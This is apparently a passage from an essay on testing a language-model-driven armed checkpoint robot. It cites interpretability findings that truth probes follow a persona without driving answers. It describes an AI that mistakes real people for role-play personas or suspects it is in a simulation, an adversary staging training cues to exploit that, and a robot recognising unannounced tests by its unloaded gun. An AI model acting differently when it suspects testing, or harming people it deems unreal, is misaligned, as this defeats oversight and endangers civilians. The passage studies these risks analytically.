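Even a correct reading of a model's internal state may not reveal what makes it act. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026), four families of models played a European scholar living in 1500. In that role, they accepted as true between 41% and 89% of the falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the role. A probe, a simple detector trained to read whether a model represents a statement as true, shifted along with the answers. But when Ghosh removed the internal feature that the probe was reading, the effect of the role shrank by no more than 13%, so most of the effect did not depend on that feature.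 An inspector who found a "spare civilians" feature in the robot would likewise need to remove it and test whether the robot became more willing to fire.

### From language models to a robot

A checkpoint robot might use a language model to read documents, interpret orders and plan, and separate software to recognise faces and weapons. Findings about language models are relevant to the planning but much less so to the recognition software, which has no stated values and writes no reasoning. That software may mistake a phone for a grenade however cautious the planner is. Testers would have to test the two parts separately and then together, because even a cautious planner can respond only to what the recognition software reports.

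Järviniemi and colleagues studied cybersecurity challenges and don't say how far their findings extend to other work. Folding laundry has little in common with those challenges. The checkpoint robot's work is closer, because in both cases attacking some people is part of the job and the model has to judge who is a legitimate target. The robot would also work for hours toward goals that obstacles may block, and it would probably need to summarize its morning in notes. In the July incident, the model's own summary had described real people as personas. If the robot's notes at noon called the people in the queue "role players", a term left over from last month's exercise, the robot could harm them that afternoon.

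Suppose, for illustration, that the robot wrongly suspected a simulation as often as OpenAI's model did at work. About seven of the nine hundred people it met each day would then face a guard that doubted they were real. Most would presumably still get through, since a robot that suspects a simulation won't necessarily fire. But the insurgent could try to raise the number, for instance by leaving blank cartridges and signs for a training exercise around the checkpoint. On the morning he wanted to get a van through, he might instead try to convince the robot that someone was testing its restraint.

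The army could make tests harder to recognise by running them unannounced at the real checkpoint, with actors queuing among the residents. This would give better evidence than any simulation. But the gun would have to be unloaded for the actors' safety, so a robot that can count its own ammunition would be able to identify the tests.
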